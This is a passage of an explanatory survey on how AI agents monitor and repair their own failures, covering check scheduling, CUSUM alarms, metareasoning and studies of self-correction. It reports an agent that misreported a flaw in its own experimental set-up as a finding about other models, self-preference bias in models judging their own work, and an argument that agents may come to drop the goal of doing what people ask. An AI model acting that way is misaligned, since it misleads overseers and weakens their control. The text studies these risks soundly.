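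Because of the square root, the agent can be quite wrong about its fault rate without much harm. If faults are four times as common as it thinks, it will check half as often as it should, but its total loss will be only 25% above the minimum. The formula assumes that faults occur at random. When faults have a known trigger, such as a reissued manual, checking right after the trigger works better than checking on any timer.

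It also assumes that nobody else will notice the fault. Suppose instead that technicians' complaints reveal each fault after $D$ hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. At a random moment, a fault is then present with probability about $\lambda D$, and finding it saves another $D$ hours of loss on average. A single check therefore saves about $\lambda L D^2$, which exceeds its cost $c$ only if $D$ is greater than $\sqrt{c/(\lambda L)}$, or about 2.6 hours in this example. If complaints reveal faults sooner than that on average, the agent should rely on them instead of checking.

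Real checks also miss faults. Suppose each check has an independent 50% chance of missing a fault. On average, the agent will then miss a fault once before finding it, so the fault will last one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The second term of the cost becomes $3\lambda L T/2$, and the best interval falls to about 2.1 hours.

The best interval is quite different if the misses are not independent. The heating agent's checker, for example, never catches an outdated page. Running it every minute instead of every hour would not help, because it would miss the same faults each time. The harm from these faults therefore does not depend on $T$. If half of all faults are of this kind, the check is useful only for the other half, and the best interval rises to about 5.2 hours. Although the check misses 50% of faults in both cases, independent misses are a reason to run it more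 often, while permanent misses are a reason to run it less often and add a different kind of check. Codex's checks in the server task covered only preset conditions, so many of their misses were probably permanent.

### Running, inspecting and replacing

Machine-maintenance models add a third option. The operator of a machine whose condition is hidden can keep running it, pay to inspect it, or replace it without inspecting it. The best choice depends on the probability $b$ that the machine is faulty.

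Suppose the heating agent is about to start an eight-hour day during which it can't intervene. A faulty retriever would waste 240 minutes. Inspecting the retriever takes 1 minute, and restoring it to a working version takes 20. If $b$ is the probability that the retriever is faulty, the expected time lost, in minutes, is $240b$ for running as is, 20 for restoring at once, and $1 + 20b$ for inspecting first and restoring only if necessary. Running as is loses the least time when $b$ is below about 0.5%, and restoring at once loses the least when $b$ is above 95%. Inspecting first is best between those values because the agent is unsure enough for the result to affect its choice.

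In the full models, which operations researchers usually formulate as partially observable Markov decision processes, the operator makes this choice repeatedly and $b$ changes over time. If no evidence arrives between inspections, $b$ rises predictably and the best policy amounts to a fixed schedule. If evidence arrives, the operator should adjust the time of the next inspection accordingly.

These models typically assume that a replacement puts the machine back in good condition. That is reasonable for a worn bearing, but a fresh copy of the heating agent's retriever would make the same mistakes with the new manuals.

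### Alarms triggered by evidence

If the agent learns whether each answer was right, it can use that evidence to decide when to look more closely. One way to do this is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The test adds up small pieces of evidence and raises an alarm once the total is large enough.

Suppose the heating agent normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and the fault it wants to detect would lower this to 60%. A failure is four times as likely with the fault (40%) as without it (10%), while a success is two thirds as likely. The test adds the logarithms of these ratios:

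$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n), \qquad x_n = \begin{cases} \ln 4 \approx 1.39 & \text{after a failure} \\ \ln \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.41 & \text{after a success.} \end{cases}$$

Without the floor at zero, a year of good answers would build up a large negative sum, which a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could sound. With a threshold of 4, three failures in a row raise the alarm because they add up to 4.16. Two failures, a success and two more failures also raise it, but a rule that waited for three failures in a row would miss that sequence.

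A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real faults. At a threshold of 4, the alarm comes on average about 12 answers after the fault, and a healthy agent raises a false alarm about once in 450 answers. At 6, the delay rises to about 19 answers, but false alarms fall to roughly one in 3,400. Raising the threshold by 1 adds about three answers of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer.

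The best choice depends on how much time each mistake wastes. If an agent answers ten questions an hour, with the same fault rate and losses as before, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, a threshold of 4 loses about 0.40 minutes per hour and a threshold of 6 about 0.31. Both lose less time than the best schedule of perfect checks, but only if grading the answers takes no time. Spending even two seconds grading each answer would make the schedule better again. Evidence-driven alarms therefore suit agents that receive results anyway, such as failed tests or users' corrections.

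The test also has to be tuned to a fault of a particular size. The course slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give the corresponding rule for measurements such as response times. To detect an upward shift of size $\delta$, the chart subtracts the normal average and $\delta/2$ from each measurement before adding it to the sum. Among all such charts with the same average time between false alarms, this one detects that shift soonest. A chart tuned for small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa. In the heating agent's case, a decline from 90% to 80% would leave the sum drifting downwards between failures, so the alarm could take a very long time to sound.

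The result of a check that takes little computation can also trigger one that takes more. In *Crossing Boundaries*, Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz had a robot look for the door of the research lab in a corridor where every sign was the same blue. With only a colour detector, which used little computing power but could not tell the signs apart, the robot stopped at the first door, which was wrong. With only a slower, accurate detector that compared detailed image features, it drove past the right door before it could recognise the sign. In the combined version, the colour detector ran while the robot moved. When it detected something blue, the robot paused and ran the slower detector, so it did not mistake either of the first two doors for the lab's. This works because the colour detector rarely misses the right sign; when it does, the robot does not run the accurate detector on that sign.

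Four fixed rules controlled the switching, including one for returning to the colour detector after ten seconds without a match. In the terms used earlier, this is regulatory feedback that determines when a more demanding process should start.

### The metacognitive loop in a changing world

An agent can also raise an alarm whenever its expectations fail. Anderson and Perlis describe a metacognitive loop in which the agent notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response. They argue for monitoring the agent's own performance partly because the agent is comparatively small, while the world is too large to monitor in full. Nobody knows in advance which changes in the world will matter, but the agent's performance shows which ones affect it.

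Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, tested the idea on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each situation. In these experiments, the program took the action with the highest estimate, except for the 5% of the time when it acted at random to keep exploring.

The learner moved around an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the rewards changed abruptly, and the learner continued for another 10,000. In a mild case, rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, and in a severe one, rewards of 10 and −10 did. The researchers tested 22 such changes, 20 times each, and scored the learner by the reward it collected as a share of the maximum possible.

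An ordinary Q-learner eventually adapts to a change, but it did worse after more severe changes (a correlation of −0.85). When the learner missed an expected reward three times in a row, the simplest monitor erased everything the learner had learned. A more sensitive monitor also counted an anomaly when a reward took three times as long as expected, or when average reward fell to 85% of its expected level. Two other versions kept what the learner had learned and made it explore more for 2,000 moves. The last version estimated how serious the anomalies were to decide whether to start over or explore.

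| Version | Response to three anomalies | Score over all moves after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | Starts over | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive monitor | Starts over | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Acts at random 80% of the time | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Same at first, falling back to 5% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
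| Graded response | Starts over or explores, depending on severity | 0.567 | – |

The sensitive monitor did little better than the simple one because it responded too often. In some runs it discarded three or four sets of learned values, although the researchers had changed the rewards only once. The graded version avoided this by waiting 2,000 moves after each response before responding again, which gave the response time to work. Steady exploration had the lowest score overall but the highest at the end, so how good a response looks can depend on when one measures it.

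Anderson and colleagues summarise when such monitoring improves performance in a simple inequality,

$$D \times V > F \times I,$$

where $D$ is the number of real changes detected, $V$ the average value of responding to one, $F$ the number of false alarms and $I$ the average cost of an unnecessary response. An agent that raises ten false alarms for every real one still gains if a real detection is worth more than ten times the cost of a false alarm. Starting over makes $I$ large, and this is why the simple monitor did worse than no monitor at all after mild changes. They account separately for the time and memory that monitoring takes.

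The average gains are modest, and the researchers designed the graded version after seeing how the earlier ones had failed on the same 22 changes, so its lead might shrink elsewhere. The exact numbers matter little to the more general result that the size of the response should match the size of the problem. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) applies the same idea to a learner that monitors its own stability. The learner restricts its learning when stability falls and gradually lifts the restriction afterwards, instead of choosing between carrying on and starting again.

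One weakness is that the learner seldom notices when a corner that used to lose it points starts to earn them, because it has learned to stay away. Its performance still matches its expectations, so nothing triggers an alarm. The heating agent would have the same problem if it stopped using an unreliable search tool that was later fixed.

A Q-learner would eventually adapt to most changes without a monitor. But many deployed systems do not keep learning, often because random exploration would be dangerous or because continual training could make their behaviour drift. Anderson and colleagues point out that in these systems, a change keeps hurting performance until something detects it and acts.

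### Deciding whether to deliberate

These calculations also take effort. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of thinking as an action that an agent should take only if it is worth the time. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs that computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

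Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this to the board game Othello. Their program estimated which positions were most worth examining and looked at those first. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining far fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine.

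To make the estimates quick to compute, the program assumed that each step of search would be its last before it moved. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption does not hold in general. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain that it makes an agent stop too early, since changing a decision often takes more than one new piece of evidence. For example, one alarm from the half-minute check for outdated pages does not justify the remedy when the only one available takes fifteen minutes. But if a second check, whose errors are independent of the first's, also raises an alarm, the chance that the page is outdated rises to 46%, and the remedy becomes worthwhile. Running the second check only after a first alarm saves about a quarter of a minute per question on average, after subtracting the time spent on both checks. An agent that valued each check as if it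 were the last would never run the first, because that check alone could not change its decision.

Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the heating agent with its five-minute search, knowing for certain whether a page was outdated would be worth 2.75 minutes, so it should run at most 5.5 half-minute checks per question on average. A particular question can still deserve more, because if the evidence stays evenly balanced, the next check is as informative as the first, and the time already spent is no reason to stop. A strict cap on the number of checks can therefore cut off deliberation that is still worth the time.

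Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent would have to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile, then whether making that decision was worthwhile, and so on. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described such a regress in 1949 when he asked whether a person who reflects intelligently on how to act must first reflect on how best to reflect.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, proposes ending the regress with a lightweight monitor that decides only whether the agent should think or act. The monitor responds like a reflex to a few easily available cues, such as the stakes and the time left. It runs again after every episode of thinking, so the agent can still reflect on its own reflection when that seems useful. The regress stops because the agent does not deliberate about the monitor's decision, and because the monitor uses so few resources that they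 can be ignored. In Icard's simulations, a simple rule that set the amount of thinking by the importance of the problem and the resources thinking required did better than any fixed amount.

Icard also describes a program that looks at the length of a list and then picks one of three sorting methods. It sorts faster than any of the three alone, but its rule is useless for any other task, as is usually the case with rules that take little computation.

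Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem, so an agent that tried to do it fully would seldom benefit. They suggest instead looking for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, and letting that program think or act as it does. The designer then does the difficult reasoning in advance. For the heating agent, someone can calculate once that a check every 3.7 hours is best and set a timer. Training can also do this work in advance. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the value of computation to define a reward that teaches language models to reason at length only when the benefit justifies the extra computation.

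In these solutions, a fixed or slowly changing rule determines when the agent reconsiders. The rule is only as good as its assumptions. If faults become ten times as common, the interval stays at 3.7 hours unless something tracks the fault rate and resets the timer, and that tracking also takes resources.

### What an agent reconsiders when it gets stuck

Lack of progress is one of the easiest warning signs for an agent to detect. Suppose the heating agent's planner has tried five wordings of a search and found nothing about a certain valve. It could try a sixth, look in the repair reports instead, ask the technician for the model number, or test whether the retriever works. Each option addresses a different possible cause of the failure.

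In the essay *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, the AI safety researcher James Lucassen asks when an agent should "step back", meaning stop working on its current approach and look again at the goal behind it. An agent that never steps back follows its first idea to the end, while one that does so constantly never gets far with any idea. Lucassen proposes that an agent should step back exactly when doing so would change its current subgoal. If it steps back too early, it spends time concluding that it should carry on, and if it does so too late, it keeps working on something it would have dropped after a moment's thought.

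This criterion closely resembles the principle that a check is worth nothing unless it could change what the agent does next. It doesn't account for how much the change would gain, so an agent that followed it strictly would interrupt its work to switch to a barely better plan. Lucassen considered an alternative based on maximising utility but rejected it as stronger than the argument needed. An agent also cannot apply the criterion directly, because it has to step back to find out whether stepping back would change anything. An outside evaluator can come closer to applying it by copying the agent partway through a task, making the copy reconsider, and comparing what the two do next.

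Lucassen worries about what else an agent might reconsider once it is good at this. Because stepping back is useful in almost every task, training may make it a very general habit. An agent could then reconsider the subgoal of doing what people ask, and drop that subgoal if its behaviour had depended on never examining it. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) develop the argument in a paper of the same title, which calls the mechanism counterfactual priority change and proposes early tests for it.

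The argument needs several steps to hold, and Lucassen cites human behavior as evidence against one of them. People readily give up on a bad way of opening a jar, yet may spend years on a career they would abandon if they thought about it. Capable agents may be equally uneven in what they reconsider. A reader replied that people usually step back when something fails, and life plans rarely fail outright. Agents doing very hard work will fail often, the reader argued, so they will have more occasions to question their larger goals. Lucassen accepted that this weakened the comparison with people.

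One possible compromise, also raised in a discussion of the essay, is to train agents to notice recent mistakes quickly but leave them slow to question old decisions. An agent that got stuck because of an old decision would then occasionally need a restart from outside. The heating agent, for example, would give up on a bad search within seconds but might go months without questioning a wrong assumption about how the manuals store their dates.

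## How well do present agents notice and correct their own failures?

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues published the most direct measurement so far of whether agents notice failures that nobody points out to them. The server programs described earlier came from one of the study's five tasks. For every failure, the researchers recorded whether the program's checks raised an alarm and whether the agent that wrote the program could repair it.

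### Scoring detection and repair on the same failures

The agents in the study write programs that carry out a task without calling a language model at every step. An agent runs its program, studies what went wrong, revises the code, tests the revision and repeats. It keeps a revision only if the program performs the task better, so the process does not reward reliable checks in the program.

Two of the tasks are the arcade games Seaquest, in which a submarine picks up divers while avoiding sharks and conserving oxygen, and Kangaroo, in which the player climbs from platform to platform. The third is Craftax, an open-ended survival game. The fourth is adding and removing servers. In the fifth, AppWorld, the program compiles a daily report from simulated services such as email, payments and music. Codex, running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the programs for the main results. Claude Code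 and five open models repeated parts of the study.

The rounds of improvement increased the time that Codex's server programs met their target from 0.7 to about 15 of 16 hours, compared with 15.6 for a simple policy written by hand. For some programs, the instructions also required the author to state what each rule relied on and to write a check for it. Each check runs at every step and returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or, when it does not apply, no verdict.

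The researchers then froze the programs, let them run without their authors, and changed the environment. In one change, new servers took fifteen minutes to start instead of three. In another, the payment service listed only sent transactions unless the program requested both kinds. Separate AI sessions wrote nearly all the changes without seeing the programs, and the researchers kept a change only if the task was still possible.

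Each program ran for ten episodes under each change, and it counted as failing if it lost more than half of its original score. A monitor detected the failure if it raised an alarm in at least half of those episodes. Whether or not anything had raised an alarm, the researchers then called the author back for one repair session without telling it what had changed. The detection gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u \in F} (1 - d_u)\, r_u,$$

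where $F$ is the set of failures, $d_u$ is 1 if the monitor detected failure $u$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_u$ is 1 if the agent repaired it and 0 otherwise. A missed failure that the agent could not have repaired adds nothing to the gap, because an alarm would not have helped.

### Missed failures and successful repairs

The table gives the share of failures that each kind of monitor missed, for programs by Codex that contained their own checks.

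| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule, a single line of code, raises an alarm when an episode's successes, such as rescues or hours on target, fall below half of the program's usual number. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the server task, it missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised a false alarm in at most 5% of unchanged episodes. AppWorld has no such rule because the program there cannot check whether its report is correct.

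The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from twenty ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when a new episode falls outside them. It missed few failures in the same three tasks, but it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment changed and the program kept working. In Craftax it was useless because it raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days.

The programs' own checks missed more failures and also raised alarms when there was no failure. In Seaquest, they raised alarms in 21% of unchanged episodes, and when they raised an alarm in a changed case, it was a failure only about half the time. Moving the alarm threshold did not help. A rule sensitive enough to miss only 11% of the Seaquest failures raised alarms in 79% of unchanged episodes.

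Programs written by other models had similar problems, missing 65% of failures in the server task and 82% in AppWorld. Further rounds of improvement helped, with the share of failures missed by server programs falling from 95% to 79% to 64% over three generations, although nobody was selecting for better checks.

Of the failures that had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. It made no difference whether the call to Codex came with a detailed report, a bare alert or no information. The repair counts include programs that had no checks, and the Seaquest repairs come from a different set of changes than the 52% in the table. Among programs with checks, the detection gap was 48%, 64% and 89% in the three tasks.

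Codex's repairs also rarely caused large losses in the original environment. In AppWorld, only one of its 58 repair sessions produced a program that lost more than half of its original performance, compared with more than a fifth of the open models' sessions. But the repaired programs did no better than before under changes other than the ones they were repaired for.

A small detection gap can be a sign that an agent is poor at repair. In the server task, the gap was 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 9% for gemma-4-31B, the two weaker models, whose repairs usually failed. Codex, by contrast, could also recognise failures when asked. Given unlabelled recordings of its own Seaquest programs, it correctly reported a changed environment in all 120 episodes from failing runs and in none of the 80 unchanged ones.

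### A check that never applied

One of Codex's Seaquest programs shows how a correct check can miss a complete failure. The program checked that touching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. In one of the changed environments, divers turned and swam away whenever the submarine came within 40 pixels, so the submarine kept chasing them and never touched one. The check applied only on contact, so it produced no result in any of the ten episodes. The program's other checks passed because steering, firing and oxygen worked as before. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the program raised no alarm.

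The heating agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it checks that when two retrieved pages have dates, the later one comes first. Once the new manuals store the date in another field, the check finds no dates to compare, so it cannot fail, whatever order the pages are in.

Cao and colleagues state the limit behind such cases as an inequality. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the evidence a monitor sees when the program is healthy, and $P_1$ its distribution when the program is failing. Then

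$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0).$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a monitor counts only contradictions of the diver check, and there are none before or after the change, the distance is 0. The monitor then cannot detect the failure more often than it raises false alarms, whatever its threshold.

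Counting confirmations as well would reveal the problem, because they fall to zero when the submarine stops reaching divers. The researchers tested this on all the Seaquest programs with checks. Alarms based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of failures, while alarms that also reacted to unusual numbers of confirmations missed 15%, with about the same rate of false alarms, but the researchers had chosen these settings using the same data. When they fixed the settings in advance, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures in other sets of Codex programs, but 48% in the server programs of the other six models.

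A further experiment showed that the records already contained evidence of failures the monitors had missed. It left the programs unchanged and gave the monitors additional statistics of recorded variables, such as how often the number of divers on board changes. Statistics chosen with knowledge of the change cut the misses in Seaquest from 52% to 4%, while the same number of unrelated ones left them at 50%. Statistics drawn at random, without knowledge of the change, also worked when there were enough of them. The monitors missed 51% of failures with one random statistic, 25% with eight, and 4% with thirty-two.

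An agent that monitors everything can raise too many false alarms. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors caught every failure but also raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Codex recorded so many ranges that a normal episode almost always fell outside at least one, which was enough to trigger an alarm. Telling Codex to test its ranges on separate normal episodes barely helped, probably because it used too few. The general monitor avoided this problem by using more episodes and discarding ranges that failed testing.

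### Telling the author what the checks are for

In most tasks, the standard instructions presented the checks as part of playing well. They did not mention that the program would later run alone, or that an alarm would bring its author back. Cao and colleagues added one paragraph explaining that the game might change without notice and that only a broken check could call the author for repairs, and warning against alarms during normal play.

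When the instructions included this paragraph, Codex's new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures, down from 69% under the standard instructions. All sixteen programs contained a deadline for progress, such as a maximum time between two deliveries of rescued divers, while none of the sixteen written under the standard instructions did. The checks on steering, pickup and other mechanisms did not improve, and without the deadlines these programs would have missed 70% of failures. The deadlines also caused most of the false alarms, which rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes.

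A deadline works only if the program can observe its progress, so AppWorld was a harder test. The instructions already said that the program would run unattended and that a failed check would raise an alarm, but the misses fell from 95% to 0% only once Codex was told that its checks were the only way it would be called back. It then wrote checks that obtained the same information in independent ways. For example, a program would request a filtered list from the service, filter the complete list itself, and compare the two. The heating agent could compare the editions its retriever returns with a separate list of current manuals.

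These checks raised no alarms on normal days, but they made the programs about three times as long, and the programs' reports were correct on 96% of normal days instead of 100%.

The researchers wrote down beforehand that they expected the informed checks to still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld. Both predictions were wrong, which makes the result more convincing. For Codex, much of the gap came from what the instructions left out. Adding the same paragraph to the instructions did little for the open models. In AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B still missed 84% of failures, Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87%, and gemma-4-31B missed all of them. Without the paragraph, Mistral had missed only 51%, but half of the programs it wrote then contained a check that raised an alarm every day.

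Practice with failures was less useful than an explanation of purpose. Some Codex sessions received both the paragraph and a tool for trying out their checks in five changed versions of Seaquest. Their programs missed 17% of failures under new changes, compared with 6% for programs from sessions that received only the paragraph. This difference is uncertain, but the tool did not produce the improvement the researchers expected.

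### The cost of a late alarm

To measure how much missed failures reduced success, the researchers replayed ten-day deployments. In each one, the environment changed before day four, and the first alarm triggered a single repair session. They then divided the total success over the ten days by what the original program would have achieved without the change.

| What calls Codex | Seaquest | Servers | AppWorld |
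|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

These figures cover deployments in which the program failed, and the programs were written under the standard instructions. In AppWorld, the informed programs' checks raised the value to 0.90, as good as a call on the day of the change.

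Better repair would have helped very little without better failure detection. If every repair triggered by the programs' own checks had restored full performance, the gain would have been 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in the server task. The two weaker open models were limited by repair instead. The general monitor called them in time, but they could seldom repair the program, so the value rose only from 0.38 to about 0.46.

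Part of the loss in Seaquest came from false alarms. In 24 of 61 deployments, the agent's own checks triggered the only repair session before the environment had changed, and in 22 they never triggered it. If these false alarms had not used up the session, the checks would have reached 0.60, still well below the general monitor.

The general monitor also made needless calls. It opened a session in 83% of the server deployments with a change, including those where the program kept working, while the programs' own checks opened one in 42%. The monitor was still the better choice as long as each session was counted as a loss of less than 3.7 days of successful work. A language model that read a daily summary did worse. GLM-5.2, which had written none of the programs, reported a change before there was one in 57% of the server deployments where Codex's program later failed.

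### How far the results reach

The percentages are less certain than they look because many failures share a cause. Five changes account for 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the detection tests, counting programs with and without checks. When the researchers allowed for the small numbers of programs and changes, the 95% interval for the share of failures missed in Kangaroo ran from 8% to 100%. They could be confident that the checks miss more than half of failures only in AppWorld, where the interval ran from 73% to 93%. The AppWorld result also held in a replication with sixteen new programs. The replication was important because the researchers had chosen their definition of failure there only after two earlier definitions had produced too few failures.

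Cao and colleagues list other limits. The general monitor could learn from twenty normal episodes, which the programs' own checks lacked, and the researchers had developed it on Seaquest. The experiments with added statistics show that the records contain a signal, but not that an agent would find it unaided. The replays used recorded repair sessions and allowed only one call each. The researchers did not test an improvement process that selects programs for detecting failures as well as for scoring highly. Such a process might close the gap without special instructions.

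The study also created its failures deliberately, so it doesn't estimate how often real environments change in such ways. It does show that a high score is poor evidence of good monitoring. To learn whether an agent will notice its failures, a developer has to cause some and count how many the agent reports.

### When language models review their own reasoning

Codex could run and observe the changed environment, which helped it repair its programs. A language model that reviews its own answer to a question often has only the question and the answer to go on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called this intrinsic self-correction and tested it on the models of the time. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds.

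Scores mostly fell when the models reviewed their own answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the review request did not reverse the decline.

Huang and colleagues found that earlier experiments had reported large gains from the same procedure because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions. But a procedure that never changes a correct answer cannot lower the score, and even guessing will raise it. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different guesses from the remaining four would include the right one half the time. That alone would raise the score to about 88%.

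Without the correct answers, a model has to decide for itself which answers to change. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $a$ the chance that a review spoils a correct answer, and $b$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The score after the review is

$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b,$$

which is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

GPT-4's initial accuracy was 95.5%, so for review to raise it, the model would have to be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. At an initial accuracy of 50%, it would only have to be more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one. Reviewing every answer therefore becomes riskier as initial accuracy rises, unless the model also gets better at recognising which answers are wrong. GPT-3.5 was more likely to spoil a correct mathematics answer than to fix a wrong one.

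Huang and colleagues also compared self-correction with other uses of the same computation. A debate between several copies of a model, with nine responses in total, scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. An earlier study had reported big gains from revision on a writing task with strict requirements, but its first prompt had left some of those requirements out. When Huang and colleagues included them from the start, the first draft scored 81.8% and the revised text 75.1%.

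### Producing an answer and verifying it

When checking an answer is easier than producing it, a model can catch and reject mistakes that it could not have avoided making. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. Similarly, a program may be hard to write but easy to test.

Other tasks offer no such shortcut, so a model reviewing its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models of that period were weak at finding errors but could correct them once told where they were. Similarly, Codex's repairs usually succeeded once something had called it.

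Giving a model a different question from the one it has already answered can make verification easier. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) hides a fact from the original problem, adds the proposed answer, and asks the model to work out the hidden fact. If a train covers 120 kilometres in two hours and the proposed speed is 60 kilometres an hour, the model should be able to recover the 120. A mismatch suggests that the answer is wrong. The method improved correction without outside feedback, so the negative results of 2023 did not apply to every form of self-review. But the test problems averaged only 52 words, and their answers were mostly numbers or names. It is seldom possible to work backwards so cleanly from an open-ended answer, such as advice on repairing a boiler.

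Agents usually get stronger evidence about their work by running it than by rereading it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents carried out research and criticised each other's studies. When agents reviewed only the text, they often overlooked errors in the experimental code. Running the code and data caught flaws that those reviews had missed. The agents also routinely corrected their preliminary claims in public, and one retracted its own headline result.

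### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise it, or because it does not check what it has just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own output or in text from someone else, such as a user. If the model corrects the error in the user's text but continues without correcting it in its own, it can recognise the error.

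Models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they are able to correct, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. Fourteen open models left an average of 64.5% of such errors uncorrected. Among closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku left 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 left 41.4%. The blind spot appeared in both simple and complex tasks, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main cause.

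According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A reduction of that size would bring the average blind spot down to about 7%. Words such as "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" contains no information about the error, but it makes a correction a natural continuation of the text, whereas a confident wrong step tends to be followed by another that builds on it.

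On one set of maths problems, models wrote almost three times as many words that signal a correction in response to other people's errors as to their own, and on another about 1.7 times as many. Tsui attributes this to training. Models that have seen few examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it rarely start a correction, even if they can finish one. These words have to come at the right place, because a model that questioned every step would face a trade-off between fixing wrong answers and spoiling correct ones.

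Training can teach a model to correct its own mistakes without a prompt. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning on two attempts at the same problem. It rewards a correct second attempt, and adds a bonus if the model turned a wrong answer into a right one or a penalty if it did the reverse. Early in training, it also keeps the first attempt close to what the model would have written before training. Otherwise, the model could learn to give a better first answer and repeat it, without learning to correct anything.

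*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* counts such training among the methods that improve self-correction in practice, but also cites 2025 work in which repeated refinement made the output worse. Tsui's percentages come from models that are now more than a year old, so they should not be read as the error rates of the best models in late 2026. They better support the claim that a model can have an ability it does not normally use. Codex's checks also support this claim, with a much newer model.

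### Preferring one's own work

An agent can also err by favouring its own output over an alternative. This tendency, called self-preference, is hard to measure because a strong model's output may be the better one. The preference is a bias only if it persists when an independent standard favours the alternative.

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied twenty models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and were sometimes more biased (reported in Tech Times, *When AI Grades AI*, 2026). Developers therefore cannot rely on better general ability to remove this bias. If an engineer gave the heating agent a better search rule and let it choose by comparing answers, it might keep its own worse rule.

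An agent can also notice the symptoms of a failure but explain them wrongly. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A monitor that counted empty answers would have flagged the problem, but the agent would still have had to consider that its own set-up was the cause.

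## How can credit and blame be divided among components?

Any agent that repairs itself can blame the wrong part, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch's test, because it usually receives a result for the whole system and has to work out which part to change.

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, traces this credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and illustrates it with chess. The move that lost the game usually came before the final one, and it is often hard to identify. Blaming every move equally would work if moves contributed independently, since bad moves would then appear more often in lost games, but a sacrifice can win or lose depending on what the player does next.

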